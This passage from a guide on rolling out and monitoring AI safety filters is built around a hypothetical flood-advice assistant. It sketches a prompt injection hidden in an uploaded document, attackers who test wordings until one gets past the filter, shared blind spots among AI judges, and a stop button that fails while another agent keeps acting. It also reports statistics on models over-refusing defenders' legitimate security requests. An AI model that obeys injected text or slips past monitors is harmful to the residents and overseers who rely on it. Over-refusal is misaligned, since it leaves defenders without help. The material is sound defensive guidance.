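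The minimum standards don't apply to filters either. A 5% false-alarm rate may be tolerable when a specialist interprets each result alongside other evidence, but a filter usually acts without that review. If the flood agency accepted the same rate, its filter would block about 500 harmless replies a day.

The big advantage of a filter is that a deployer can switch it off in minutes. The FDA could remove a test from its website, but it couldn't take back the results people had already received. A filter can also run in shadow mode before anyone relies on it. These differences make a short trial of a filter easier to defend than the open sale of unreviewed tests, as long as someone with the authority to end the trial is watching the results.

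The FDA had difficulty ending a temporary measure. GAO found that on 30 September 2021 the agency was still allowing 370 COVID-19 tests onto the market without having reviewed their applications. Agency officials told the auditors that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of these tests grew, but the FDA didn't move to phase out the practice until November. It had no policy for when to start or stop allowing unreviewed tests in a future emergency.

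## Switching the filter on without causing a second incident

A filter that passed its tests can still do harm once it starts blocking live replies. It might block replies to people who smell gas, or fail at the height of a flood and take the assistant offline. Deployers can limit the damage by switching the filter on for a few users first and adding more only when the results are good. In July 2024, millions of computers crashed after a security software supplier released a file without this kind of gradual rollout.

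### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files of new detection rules to every connected machine at once so it could react quickly to new attacks.

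On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out one of these files by the route it had built for speed, although it wasn't responding to an emergency. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of "regular operations".

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule introduced in February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. The new type passed a stress test in March, and four sets of rules based on it worked normally that spring.

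One of the rules in the July file required a specific value for the 21st input. An automated checker approved the rule because the checker was also designed for machines that would supply 21 inputs. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices. Withdrawing the file didn't revive machines that had already crashed, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the machines running Falcon on Windows were back online by 29 July.

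A staged release would have prevented most of the crashes, because each machine crashed almost as soon as it used the new rule. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now sends new rules to a small group first, waits between stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

A deployer should stage both the first release of its filter and later changes, including a new threshold or one extra sentence in the policy. Staging only the first release would not have been enough, because the four earlier sets of rules all used the wildcard and would have passed every stage.

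### Four stages of release

After the CrowdStrike outage, the US agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC) published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024). It recommends that software makers release software to their own staff first, then to a small group of customers, then gradually to everyone, with an emergency stop. ACSC (2024) presents the advice as a response to the outage.

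The flood agency can follow the same order. It turned off advice after the incident, so each stage restores advice to more residents, with the filter on. If the filter performs as it did in testing, it will block about 58 of every 10,000 replies, 50 of them harmless. The limits in the table are suggestions based on that figure.

| Stage | Advance when | Roll back when | Shortest time if harm continues |
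|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on all draft replies | In one day, the filter marks fewer than 80 replies and no emergency messages | The filter slows the assistant, or gives no verdict on more than 1 reply in 1,000 | 2 hours |
| 5% of residents, about 500 replies a day | One day passes with fewer than 10 blocks, and the off switch works in a live trial | The filter blocks 10 replies in a day, or any emergency message | 2 hours |
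| 25% of residents, about 2,500 replies a day | Two days pass with fewer than 30 blocks each, and reviewers clear their queue | The filter blocks 30 replies in a day, or any emergency message | 4 hours |
| All residents | Staff keep the filter on after a weekly check | The filter blocks 120 replies in a day, or reviewers fall a day behind | Starts the same day |

A rollback must turn off the advice as well as the filter, or residents will get unfiltered advice. Staff should pick the residents for each stage at random, but leave those who depend on electrical medical equipment until last.

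The 5% stage can reveal only large faults. On a normal day, the filter should block about three replies, and the count would reach 10 by chance about one day in a thousand. If the filter were blocking 5% of harmless replies, staff would see about 25 blocks a day. They couldn't tell a false-block rate of 0.5% from one of 1% until many more residents were using the filter.

If the agency can't turn off advice, the assistant keeps sending about 10 dangerous replies a day during the rollout. At full release, a filter that misses 15% of them would stop 8 or 9 a day. If the first three stages took four days, they would let through about 29 dangerous replies that full release would have stopped, compared with two or three if they took eight hours.

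Staff can shorten shadow mode and the 5% stage because large faults usually show up quickly. Shortening the 25% stage is riskier, since some faults appear only at busy times or when people write in less common languages. Staff should never skip the off-switch test, which takes a few minutes.

A small service also takes longer to collect enough replies. At 5% of traffic, the flood agency needs a day to collect 500, while a national service with 200,000 requests a day needs 72 minutes. The agency could collect 500 in under two and a half hours by starting with half its residents, but a serious fault would then affect ten times as many people at once.

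### An urgent change at Cloudflare

In December 2025, Cloudflare was urgently changing the filter that checks for attacks in the traffic it carries for other companies' websites. Researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted to protect customers who used React (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's engineers released the main change gradually, without causing problems. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. On some older servers, this exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for around 25 minutes.

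The engineers had followed the standard procedure for their off switch, which had worked many times before, but nobody had used it on that kind of rule. The flood agency should therefore try its off switch on the real filter, with the settings it will use on the day. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident within three minutes, but it took another 21 to reverse the change.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during this outage and an earlier one. A deployer should make sure its duty manager can reach the off switch when the assistant and the usual login page are both down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company later set up backup access for 18 important services and held a drill for more than 200 staff. Cloudflare now also releases most configuration changes gradually, with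 automatic rollback.

### What happens when the filter breaks

For a public chatbot like the flood assistant, failing closed is usually better. If the filter went down for an hour, about 417 residents would see a telephone number instead of advice, and bookings could continue. Failing open would send them unfiltered advice, which many couldn't judge for themselves. It would also let anyone who can deliberately overload the filter bypass it.

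A tool that clinicians depend on may need to fail open instead. Suppose a hospital assistant finds drug allergies and test results in patients' records. It answers 300 questions an hour, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. Failing open for an hour would let through 0.3 dangerous answers on average, and a clinician might notice the mistake. Failing closed would leave all 300 questions unanswered. If one in 100 was urgent, three patients would wait for urgent care.

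Protective software has already taken down other systems at hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals on the day of the CrowdStrike failure. Of the 1,098 services it investigated, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. The study measured these disruptions from outside, over the internet, so it couldn't show whether any patients were harmed.

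The hospital can choose a setting for each function. Its assistant could fail open when clinicians look up a record, with a clear warning that the filter is down, and fail closed when it tries to order a drug. The Army battalion could similarly keep equipment manuals available to soldiers and block any action the assistant tries to take by itself.

Cloudflare now prefers a third option, "fail stale", in which a system that can't read its latest update keeps using the last version that worked. The system fails open or closed only if no such version is available. For a filter, this means keeping the previous policy and threshold ready to load.

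These settings don't help when a broken filter keeps returning verdicts. In November 2025, a faulty file reached the classifier that Cloudflare uses to tell human visitors from automated ones. Cloudflare (2025) explains that some servers returned errors, but others gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who had chosen to block automated visitors would have blocked large numbers of real people. A deployer can guard against this by treating the filter as broken if it suddenly blocks, say, more than 5% of replies in ten minutes.

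### Delay, flagging and appeals

A half-second delay hardly matters to someone reading one reply, but it adds ten seconds to the work of an agent that makes 20 tool calls with a check on each. The deployer also has to decide how long to wait for a verdict before treating the filter as broken. Suppose the flood agency waits two seconds, and on a busy day 3% of checks take longer. If the filter fails closed, the agency loses about 300 replies, six times as many as it loses to false blocks.

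A filter can block a suspect reply, hold it until a person approves it, or send it and flag it for later review. Flagging a sent reply can't stop the harm, but it suits mistakes that staff can put right, such as a wrong date for a sandbag delivery. Suspect advice about generators or electricity needs to be blocked or held. The flood agency could use two thresholds on the same score, blocking these replies above 0.9 and holding them for review between 0.7 and 0.9.

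When the filter blocks a reply, the resident should see a short explanation, a telephone number and a button to request review by a person. The agency might promise to answer urgent appeals within 10 minutes and the rest by the next day. The number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because most people will probably give up or rephrase the question. If one person in ten appeals, 50 wrongly blocked replies will produce only five appeals.

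### How many reviewers a threshold requires

Reviewing a held reply takes longer than quickly checking whether the filter was right to block one, because the reviewer has to read the conversation, decide whether to release the reply and perhaps write to the user. Three minutes per held reply is a reasonable guess.

If the national service reviews everything its filter flags, and each reviewer works 7.5 hours a day, the workload will depend heavily on whether the false-block rate is 0.5% or 9%.

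| | False-block rate 0.5% | False-block rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items a day | 1,169 | 18,152 |
| Review time at three minutes each | 58 hours | 908 hours |
| Reviewers needed each day | 8 | 121 |

The service should therefore set the threshold with its review team's capacity in mind. If *C* is the number of items the team can review in a day, *H* the number of harmful items the filter catches and *N* the number of harmless items in the traffic, the highest false-block rate the team can handle is

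(*C* − *H*) / *N*.

If the filter catches 170 harmful items a day, three reviewers spending a minute on each item could handle a false-block rate of about 0.6%. At three minutes per item, they can check only 450 items a day, which lowers the limit to about 0.14%. Staying within that limit requires a higher threshold. If the filter then misses too much harm, the service will need to add reviewers, change filters, or hold only the most dangerous topics for review.

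Even eight reviewers have little spare capacity. They can handle 1,200 items a day, 31 more than the filter is expected to flag. If traffic rises by 10% for one day, 86 items remain in the queue that night, and the team needs almost three normal days to clear them. Keeping eight reviewers on duty seven days a week takes about 12 staff if each works five.

Reviewers may start releasing items out of habit, because about six in seven are harmless. A manager can check for this by slipping a few known dangerous replies into the queue each day and counting how many the reviewers release.

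### When safeguards block the people defending a system

False blocks do the most harm when they stop someone who is already dealing with an emergency. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues on behalf of security teams that when a model refuses to explain a piece of malicious software, an analyst has to do the work by hand during a live attack, while the attackers use models that don't refuse. Bianco writes for Talos, Cisco's security research group, which sells help with responding to attacks and so has a commercial reason to emphasise how easily other organisations' defences can fail.

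Bianco's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that when its staff tried to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, commercial models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and it estimates that using AI let it finish in hours what would usually take days.

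Hugging Face has an interest here too, because it hosts open models. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". But the company also wrote in its disclosure that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, studied 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had sent to three AI models while defending live networks in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make a system more secure, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

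The students didn't get fewer refusals by telling the models they had permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements and sent the requests again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include such claims.

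These figures may overstate today's problem. All three models date from 2024, and the automatic method for counting refusals flagged 50% of a sample in which human reviewers flagged 35%. The study also measured the models' own refusals, which an outside filter might not reproduce. Still, the study supports Bianco's claim that safeguards can obstruct defenders, and it comes from researchers who don't sell incident response.

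Developers can reply that trusted-user access would reduce refusals for security teams without removing safeguards for everyone else. A provider verifies a security team's identity before any incident, then relaxes the filter for its accounts, so the model no longer has to assess an unverified claim about who is asking. At the refusal rate Campbell and colleagues found, a team that asked 300 questions about malicious software would have about 103 refused. If trusted access prevented nine-tenths of those refusals, about 10 would remain.

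Such access has to be in place before an attack. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at the supplier Noma Security, complained that no leading developer offered a verified route for incident responders. SANS, a security training organisation, argues that a team needs a model it has already tested, because "an exception process is not a fallback". Trusted access still depends on the provider's service and on the provider keeping the account open, so a team that handles live attacks should probably have both trusted access and a tested fallback model.

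A deployer that adds its own filter can arrange trusted access for some staff before full release. The flood agency's investigators need to study dangerous replies about generators, and its poisons specialist needs to discuss mixed cleaning products. The agency could give them separate accounts with a looser policy, record what they do and close the accounts when the work ends. Few people should have these accounts, because anyone who stole a login would also get past the filter. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse requests, and the agency should track refusals on these accounts too.

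### Early signs of trouble

A sudden change in the number of blocks is the easiest warning sign to measure. At full release, the flood agency expects about 58 blocks a day, and the daily count would usually vary between 43 and 73 by chance. Staff should investigate any day with more than 80 blocks or fewer than 35. They should first check what they or the supplier have just changed, which requires a log of every change and when it was made. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the errors came and went and the company's status page happened to fail at the same time.

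The daily total of blocked replies can hide a serious problem for one group. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 daily replies are in Bengali, and an update makes the filter block one in 20 of the harmless ones. The total rises to only about 72, which looks like ordinary variation, but Bengali speakers now lose ten times as many replies as before. Staff should count blocks separately for each language, and check a group's figures the same day if it sends several similar complaints. CISA, FBI and ACSC also suggest watching social media, since people may describe a fault there without reporting it.

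A drop in use may mean people have moved to unapproved tools. If the battalion assistant's daily replies fall from 1,000 to 800 after the filter goes live, for example, the battalion should look into it. Network records can show visits to other AI services from Army devices, but not from personal phones. The commander should therefore ask soldiers what they are using instead, and promise not to punish them for answering. If they describe questions the filter wrongly blocked, staff can add those questions to the test set and try a revised policy in shadow mode that afternoon.

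## Managing the risk that remains

Even if the filter works as well as it did in testing, one or two dangerous replies a day will still reach the flood agency's residents. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and for how long. The agency should put the decision on one page, because a new duty manager won't read a long report in the middle of a flood.

### The residual-risk record

Governments publish forms that the flood agency can borrow from. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties*, a template for online services, has spaces for the completion date, the next review date, the reason for the review, the person responsible and the people who approved it. On an Australian government form, *Use case review and next steps*, agencies list each medium or high risk, the controls they apply to it and how those controls changed the rating. The flood agency needs to add an estimate of the filter's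 misses and the conditions for ending the approval early. Here is a completed record, with invented details.

| Entry | Flood assistant |
|---|---|
| Filter and settings | Version 2.1, threshold 0.7, checking replies and text messages |
| Permitted uses | Flood advice and inspection bookings |
| Failures not covered | Polish; photographs; conversations longer than three messages; people trying to defeat the filter; hazards outside the written policy |
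| Estimated misses | 45 of 300 dangerous test replies, or 15% (plausible range 6% to 32%). At 10 dangerous replies a day, about 1.5 reach residents (0.6 to 3.2) |
| Other safeguards | An officer approves cancellations; 50 texts an hour at most; logs kept for 90 days; off switch tested on 5 November, advice stopped in 4 minutes |
| Risk rating | High without these safeguards, medium with them |
| Accepted by | Ruth Calloway, director of resident services, on 6 November 2026 |
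| Expires | 4 February 2027. Advice then turns off unless the director renews; the filter stays on |
| Earlier withdrawal | A resident is hurt after following a reply; the filter misses any generator variant; estimated misses pass three a day; stopping takes more than 10 minutes |

The range for the miss rate is wide because the 300 replies cover only 30 hazards. Treating all 300 as independent would narrow it to about 11% to 19%, but Calloway should see the wider range.

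The list of failures not covered is the hardest entry to complete, because suppliers' categories reflect the harms they expected. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 published chatbot failures and replayed them through ten moderation systems. The commercial services caught only 10% to 50% of them. Misinformation was the most common hazard, at more than a third of the incidents, and most harmful-content filters don't check facts. The researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing, and failures that reach the news may differ from ordinary ones. The agency could read the collection in an afternoon and consider which failures its own filter would catch.

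Misses can also cluster within a category that the filter does cover. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service that missed about one in nine harmful English cases overall. It missed 4.9% of messages from perpetrators, but 36.4% of messages in which a third party reported ongoing harm. In an assistant used by worried neighbours, the filter would therefore miss a much larger share of harmful messages than the overall figure suggests. If the flood agency finds a similar gap, it should give that type of message its own line in the record.

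The person who accepts the risk must be able to turn advice off without asking anyone else. If a risk is still high after all the safeguards, *Internal review and next steps*, from an earlier Australian pilot, tells agencies to consider an outside review. The agency then records which recommendations it will follow and whether it accepts the remaining risk.

### What a second filter adds

A deployer may want to buy a second filter to catch what the first one misses. The national service receives 200 harmful requests a day, and its filter misses 30 of them. If a second filter has the same 15% miss rate and makes its mistakes independently, it will miss 15% of those 30, leaving four or five. But if it misses 60% of those 30, 18 will remain. Its overall miss rate can still be 15%, because it misses only 12 of the 170 requests that the first filter catches.

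Overlap also reduces the benefit of the second filter, which stops only 12 more harmful requests a day instead of 25 or 26. If its false-block rate is 0.5% and it rarely blocks the same harmless requests as the first, it could add up to 999 false blocks a day. Only about one in 84 of its additional blocks would then stop a harmful request.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best available measurement of this overlap. Yang gave 560 harmful agent actions, such as dangerous commands, to several general-purpose AI models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. At that rate, 15 of the national service's 30 misses would remain.

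Adding the rules to one of those judges worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the two together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules look for patterns in the text and don't use a language model, so they tend to miss different actions than the judge does. However, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection from a field they weren't written for. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the rules, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

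Yang found no clear advantage from pairing judges made by different companies. Improving a safeguard's own score didn't necessarily help either. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but a group of three judges would have caught all the additional cases anyway.

### Why filters share errors

Filters trained on similar examples learn to detect similar kinds of harm. If the public collections of harmful text contain thousands of threats but almost no bad advice about generators, filters that two companies train on them will probably both miss the generator reply. Developers may also adapt their filters from the same underlying model, and any weakness in that model can carry over.

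AI models in general make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, although random guessing would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The study used exam questions rather than safety verdicts, but it suggests that buying the two best filters on the market may not provide two filters that fail independently.

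Hard cases can cause shared mistakes too, in addition to shared training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Yang tried to estimate how much of his judges' overlap came from some actions being hard to judge. His estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method, so he concluded that the data couldn't settle the question.

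Having several filters vote can be worse than using one good filter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. A deployer that blocks a reply when any filter flags it avoids this problem, but also blocks every acceptable reply that any filter wrongly flags.

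*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a safeguard that fails in different cases from the existing ones can be worth more than one that fails less often. For the national service, a second filter with a 30% miss rate and independent errors would leave nine harmful requests, half as many as the overlapping filter with a 15% miss rate. Word lists and trained models may complement each other in this way. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined 257,210 sentences that had passed four filters, including word lists, of the kind used to clean training data. Three newer guardrails each flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences, often for privacy, intellectual property or political content, though some of those flags may be false alarms.

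The flood agency can measure overlap on its own test set before paying for a second filter. It has 45 dangerous replies that the first filter missed, so staff can run the second filter on those and count how many it also misses. If it misses 27, the overlap is 60%, with a plausible range of about 45% to 73%. That range is narrow enough to show that the two filters' errors aren't independent.

### Safeguards for what filters miss

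*UniGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter of the same name and warns deployers not to treat it as a complete solution. It recommends using the filter with human oversight, logging, a way to appeal and limits on the wider system. Many of these measures work without recognising harmful text, so they are less likely to fail on the same cases as a filter.

| Safeguard | Failures it addresses | What still gets through |
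|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Actions the assistant never needs to take, whatever the reason for attempting them | Bad advice, and misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Human approval | Consequential actions that a competent person would recognise as wrong | Errors the approver can't see or has no time to check |
| Rate limits | Mass mistakes, and repeated attempts to find wording that beats the filter | A single serious mistake |
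| Logging | Harm that someone discovers later, and victims who need a correction | Everything, until someone reads the log |
| A tested way to stop | Harm that is continuing, including harm nobody understands yet | Whatever happened before someone noticed |

Suppose a document uploaded to the flood assistant contains a hidden instruction to text all 4,000 registered residents that their street is safe to return to. The message looks like an ordinary notice, so the filter passes it. If the assistant has permission to text only the resident it is talking to, the attack fails. If it can text everyone but an officer must approve any message to more than one person, the officer will probably stop it. If the assistant is limited to 50 texts an hour and someone notices after half an hour, 25 residents would receive the message instead of 4,000. Staff could then use the logs to identify the 25 who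 need an urgent correction.

A rate limit can also slow down an attacker who is testing different wordings. If the attacker needs 100 attempts to find one that gets past the filter, and the agency suspends an account for the rest of the hour after five blocked messages, the search takes about 20 hours. The attacker could shorten that by opening more accounts.

But most of these measures would do nothing about a single reply that tells one resident to run a generator indoors. The agency could have an officer approve every reply about equipment, electricity or chemicals. If these replies make up a tenth of the traffic, there would be 1,000 to check each day, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. If the agency can't spare that much staff time, it can replace the assistant's answers on these topics with a fixed leaflet that a fire officer has approved.

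Human approval works only if someone is there to give it. One of the judges in Yang's experiment sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a person would have stopped all 47, and 9.8% if nobody was available. A supplier may be quoting the lower figure by counting referrals as catches, so the agency should ask how referrals were counted and check who handles them overnight.

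Logs are harder to use when different companies hold them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the known difficulties. The flood agency's model, filter and text-messaging service may keep separate records. If the agency's software attaches the same reference number to a request in all three, staff can trace a bad message in minutes. Otherwise they may have to match the records by time, which is slow and unreliable when the assistant is busy.

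A stop button can appear to have worked when it hasn't. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which an operator suspends a military logistics system and sees a confirmation, but another agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. The article recommends measuring how long it takes to withdraw the system's authority everywhere and checking the result against independent records.

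The flood agency could test this by queuing 100 texts to staff phones and pressing stop partway through. Staff should use the phone company's records, not the assistant's screen, to see when the last text went out. They should time the whole response, including noticing the problem and deciding to act. They should also repeat the test at a busy time and record the slowest result, since a dangerous delay might not show up in an average.

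### Estimating misses from traffic the filter passed

Complaints are a poor way to count misses, because people who follow bad advice may not know it was bad. Staff need to read a random sample of the replies the filter passed. If they read one in ten, each miss they find represents about ten among all the replies it passed.

Only about one in 6,600 of the flood assistant's passed replies is dangerous, so staff should sample the riskiest topics more heavily. Suppose that the 1,000 daily replies about equipment, electricity or chemicals include nearly all the dangerous ones. The agency then:

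1. draws 100 of the passed replies on these topics at random each day, for 30 days;
2. has two people label each reply separately, which takes them about 50 minutes each a day;
3. multiplies the misses they find by ten.

If they find four misses in 3,000 replies, the estimate is 40 misses for the month, with a plausible range of about 11 to 102. If the filter correctly blocked 240 dangerous replies on the same topics, its miss rate would be 40 out of 280, or 14%, with a range of about 4% to 30%. This estimate is about as imprecise as the one from the original test, but it comes from real traffic. A second month of sampling would narrow the range.

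Staff should also read some replies on other topics, though they will learn very little from them. If they read 20 a day for a month and none of the 600 is dangerous, up to about 0.5% of the 270,000 replies on those topics, or 1,350, could still be dangerous. Staff should therefore record that the estimate covers only the three riskier topics.

The people who label the sample make mistakes too. A manager can measure how often by mixing in replies known to be dangerous. If the labelers catch only nine in ten of them, the manager should divide the estimated number of filter misses by 0.9, which raises it from 40 to about 44.

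*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) similarly used a random sample to study a social network. People judged 27 of the sampled posts harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only six of those, or 22%. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 9% to 42%. Bluesky's automated labelling covered six of the ten posts it should have. Its human moderators had labelled none of the others, probably because moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported. A deployer that reviews only complaints would likewise miss harmful content that nobody reports.

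### Checks in the first quarter

Rao and colleagues describe the best monitoring frequency as an open question, so the following schedule is a suggestion. Each check needs a named person responsible for it. When GAO surveyed ten Pentagon projects, officials for three of them didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously.

| When | What staff check | What they do with the result |
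|---|---|---|
| First day | Every block, the incident variants on the live system, and whether the logs record the filter's version | Turn advice off if any variant gets through |
| First week | The daily sample of passed replies, blocks and complaints in each language, and the off switch at a busy time | Correct the policy and contact anyone who received a dangerous reply |
| First month | The first estimate of misses, and determined attempts by outsiders to beat the filter | Update the record, and have the director sign it again if the risk has grown |
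| First quarter | The full set of 1,200 labelled replies plus new examples from the logs, and at least one rival filter | Renew, replace the filter, or leave advice off |

Some events should prompt a retest immediately, whatever the calendar says.

A new model can change how often an existing filter flags harmless prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured this for filters that read a model's internal activity, keeping each filter's threshold the same when the model changed. The researchers had set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, that rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. A standard score for how well the filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones hardly moved, so a supplier could truthfully report a steady score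 while the filter flagged far more harmless prompts. In the nine comparisons where the researchers reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the rate returned to its target. The flood agency should therefore keep its harmless test replies as carefully as its dangerous ones. Because the agency's filter reads text, staff need to run the new model's replies through it.

The deployer should also retest after a filter update, but may not be told that the filter has changed. When Yang requested an AI judge by its general name, a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field in each response naming the version. The agency's software should read that field on every call and alert staff when it changes.

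Before a new use starts, it needs a new record and new dangerous examples written by someone who knows the subject. A new pattern of misuse, such as several people using the same odd phrase to get blocked advice, needs a retest and a search through old logs, because the phrase may have worked for weeks before anyone noticed it.

### When the temporary approval becomes permanent

An approval given during a crisis can easily outlast the crisis, because renewing it takes less effort than reviewing it. Expiry dates are the usual remedy, but they can remove a safeguard people still need. An EU law on scanning private messages shows both problems.

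EU privacy rules restrict the scanning of private messages, but a temporary exemption let companies voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material while lawmakers negotiated a permanent law. The EU extended the exemption in 2024. Shortly before it expired on 3 April 2026, the Parliament rejected another extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The day after the exemption expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. A new temporary exemption took effect on 31 July and runs until April 2028.

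Opponents had worried that the temporary measure was becoming permanent. The position that EU governments adopted in November 2025 would have made voluntary scanning permanent, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, wrote that the governments were legitimising "error-prone mass surveillance" (Euronews, 2025). EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) argues that the Parliament wanted to protect people's rights and that governments refused to move on safeguards. The deadline may have given the Parliament some bargaining power. The July version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, following an amendment by the Parliament, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

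The case against automatic expiry rests partly on an earlier gap, which began when the restrictions first applied in December 2020 and lasted until the exemption came into force. Reports of abuse material from the EU fell by about 58% during that gap, according to *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* by NCMEC, the US centre that receives such reports. That figure doesn't show how many reports were accurate or how many children went without help, but a fall that large suggests that a lot of detection stopped, and some of it was probably useful. The charity IWF also objects that temporary rules make children's protection depend on repeated political decisions.

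The flood agency can avoid much of this conflict if the assistant's permission to give advice expires on day 90 and the filter stays on. If the filter switched off instead while the assistant kept giving advice, about 119 additional dangerous replies would reach residents in the next two weeks. The agency should set the software to turn advice off on that date, because a written expiry date alone may change nothing.

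Losing the advice could also hurt residents if the permission expires during a flood. The agency could allow one extension of up to 14 days, signed by someone more senior than the director, with a written reason. Staff should start the renewal on day 60 and use the latest estimate of misses, not the one from the first Friday. The agency could also narrow the permission at renewal, as the EU did in July. For example, it could remove the topic of generators if nobody has asked the assistant about them for a month.

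### When the filter justifies riskier uses

Managers may also treat a filter as a reason to let the assistant do more. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI. The antibody tests of 2020 are a partial parallel, because some companies promoted them for uses that the FDA had ruled out. Road safety researchers have long disagreed about the size of a related effect, risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

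New uses could quickly cancel out a filter's benefit. Before the filter, 10 dangerous replies a day reached the flood agency's residents, and now 1.5 do. Suppose a manager cites the filter as a reason to add advice about medicines damaged by floodwater, and the system produces 25 more dangerous replies a day before filtering. Nobody has tested the filter on medicines, and it misses 40% of these replies, so 10 get through. Residents now receive 11.5 dangerous replies a day, more than before the agency bought the filter.

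Taking on some extra risk can be reasonable. A resident who has lost her insulin in a flood may need an answer at night, and a filter that works on medicines could make it safe enough for the AI to answer. The director should make that choice openly, after someone has tested the filter on the new topic. Eurasia Review likewise recommends reassessing defence systems before a new tool or permission gives the AI more authority.

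The list of permitted uses in the residual-risk record helps here, because anyone proposing a new use has to ask for a signature. The proposal should give the number of dangerous replies the new use would produce with the filter off. If that number frightens the director, she should ask for much better evidence about the filter than a test on generators.
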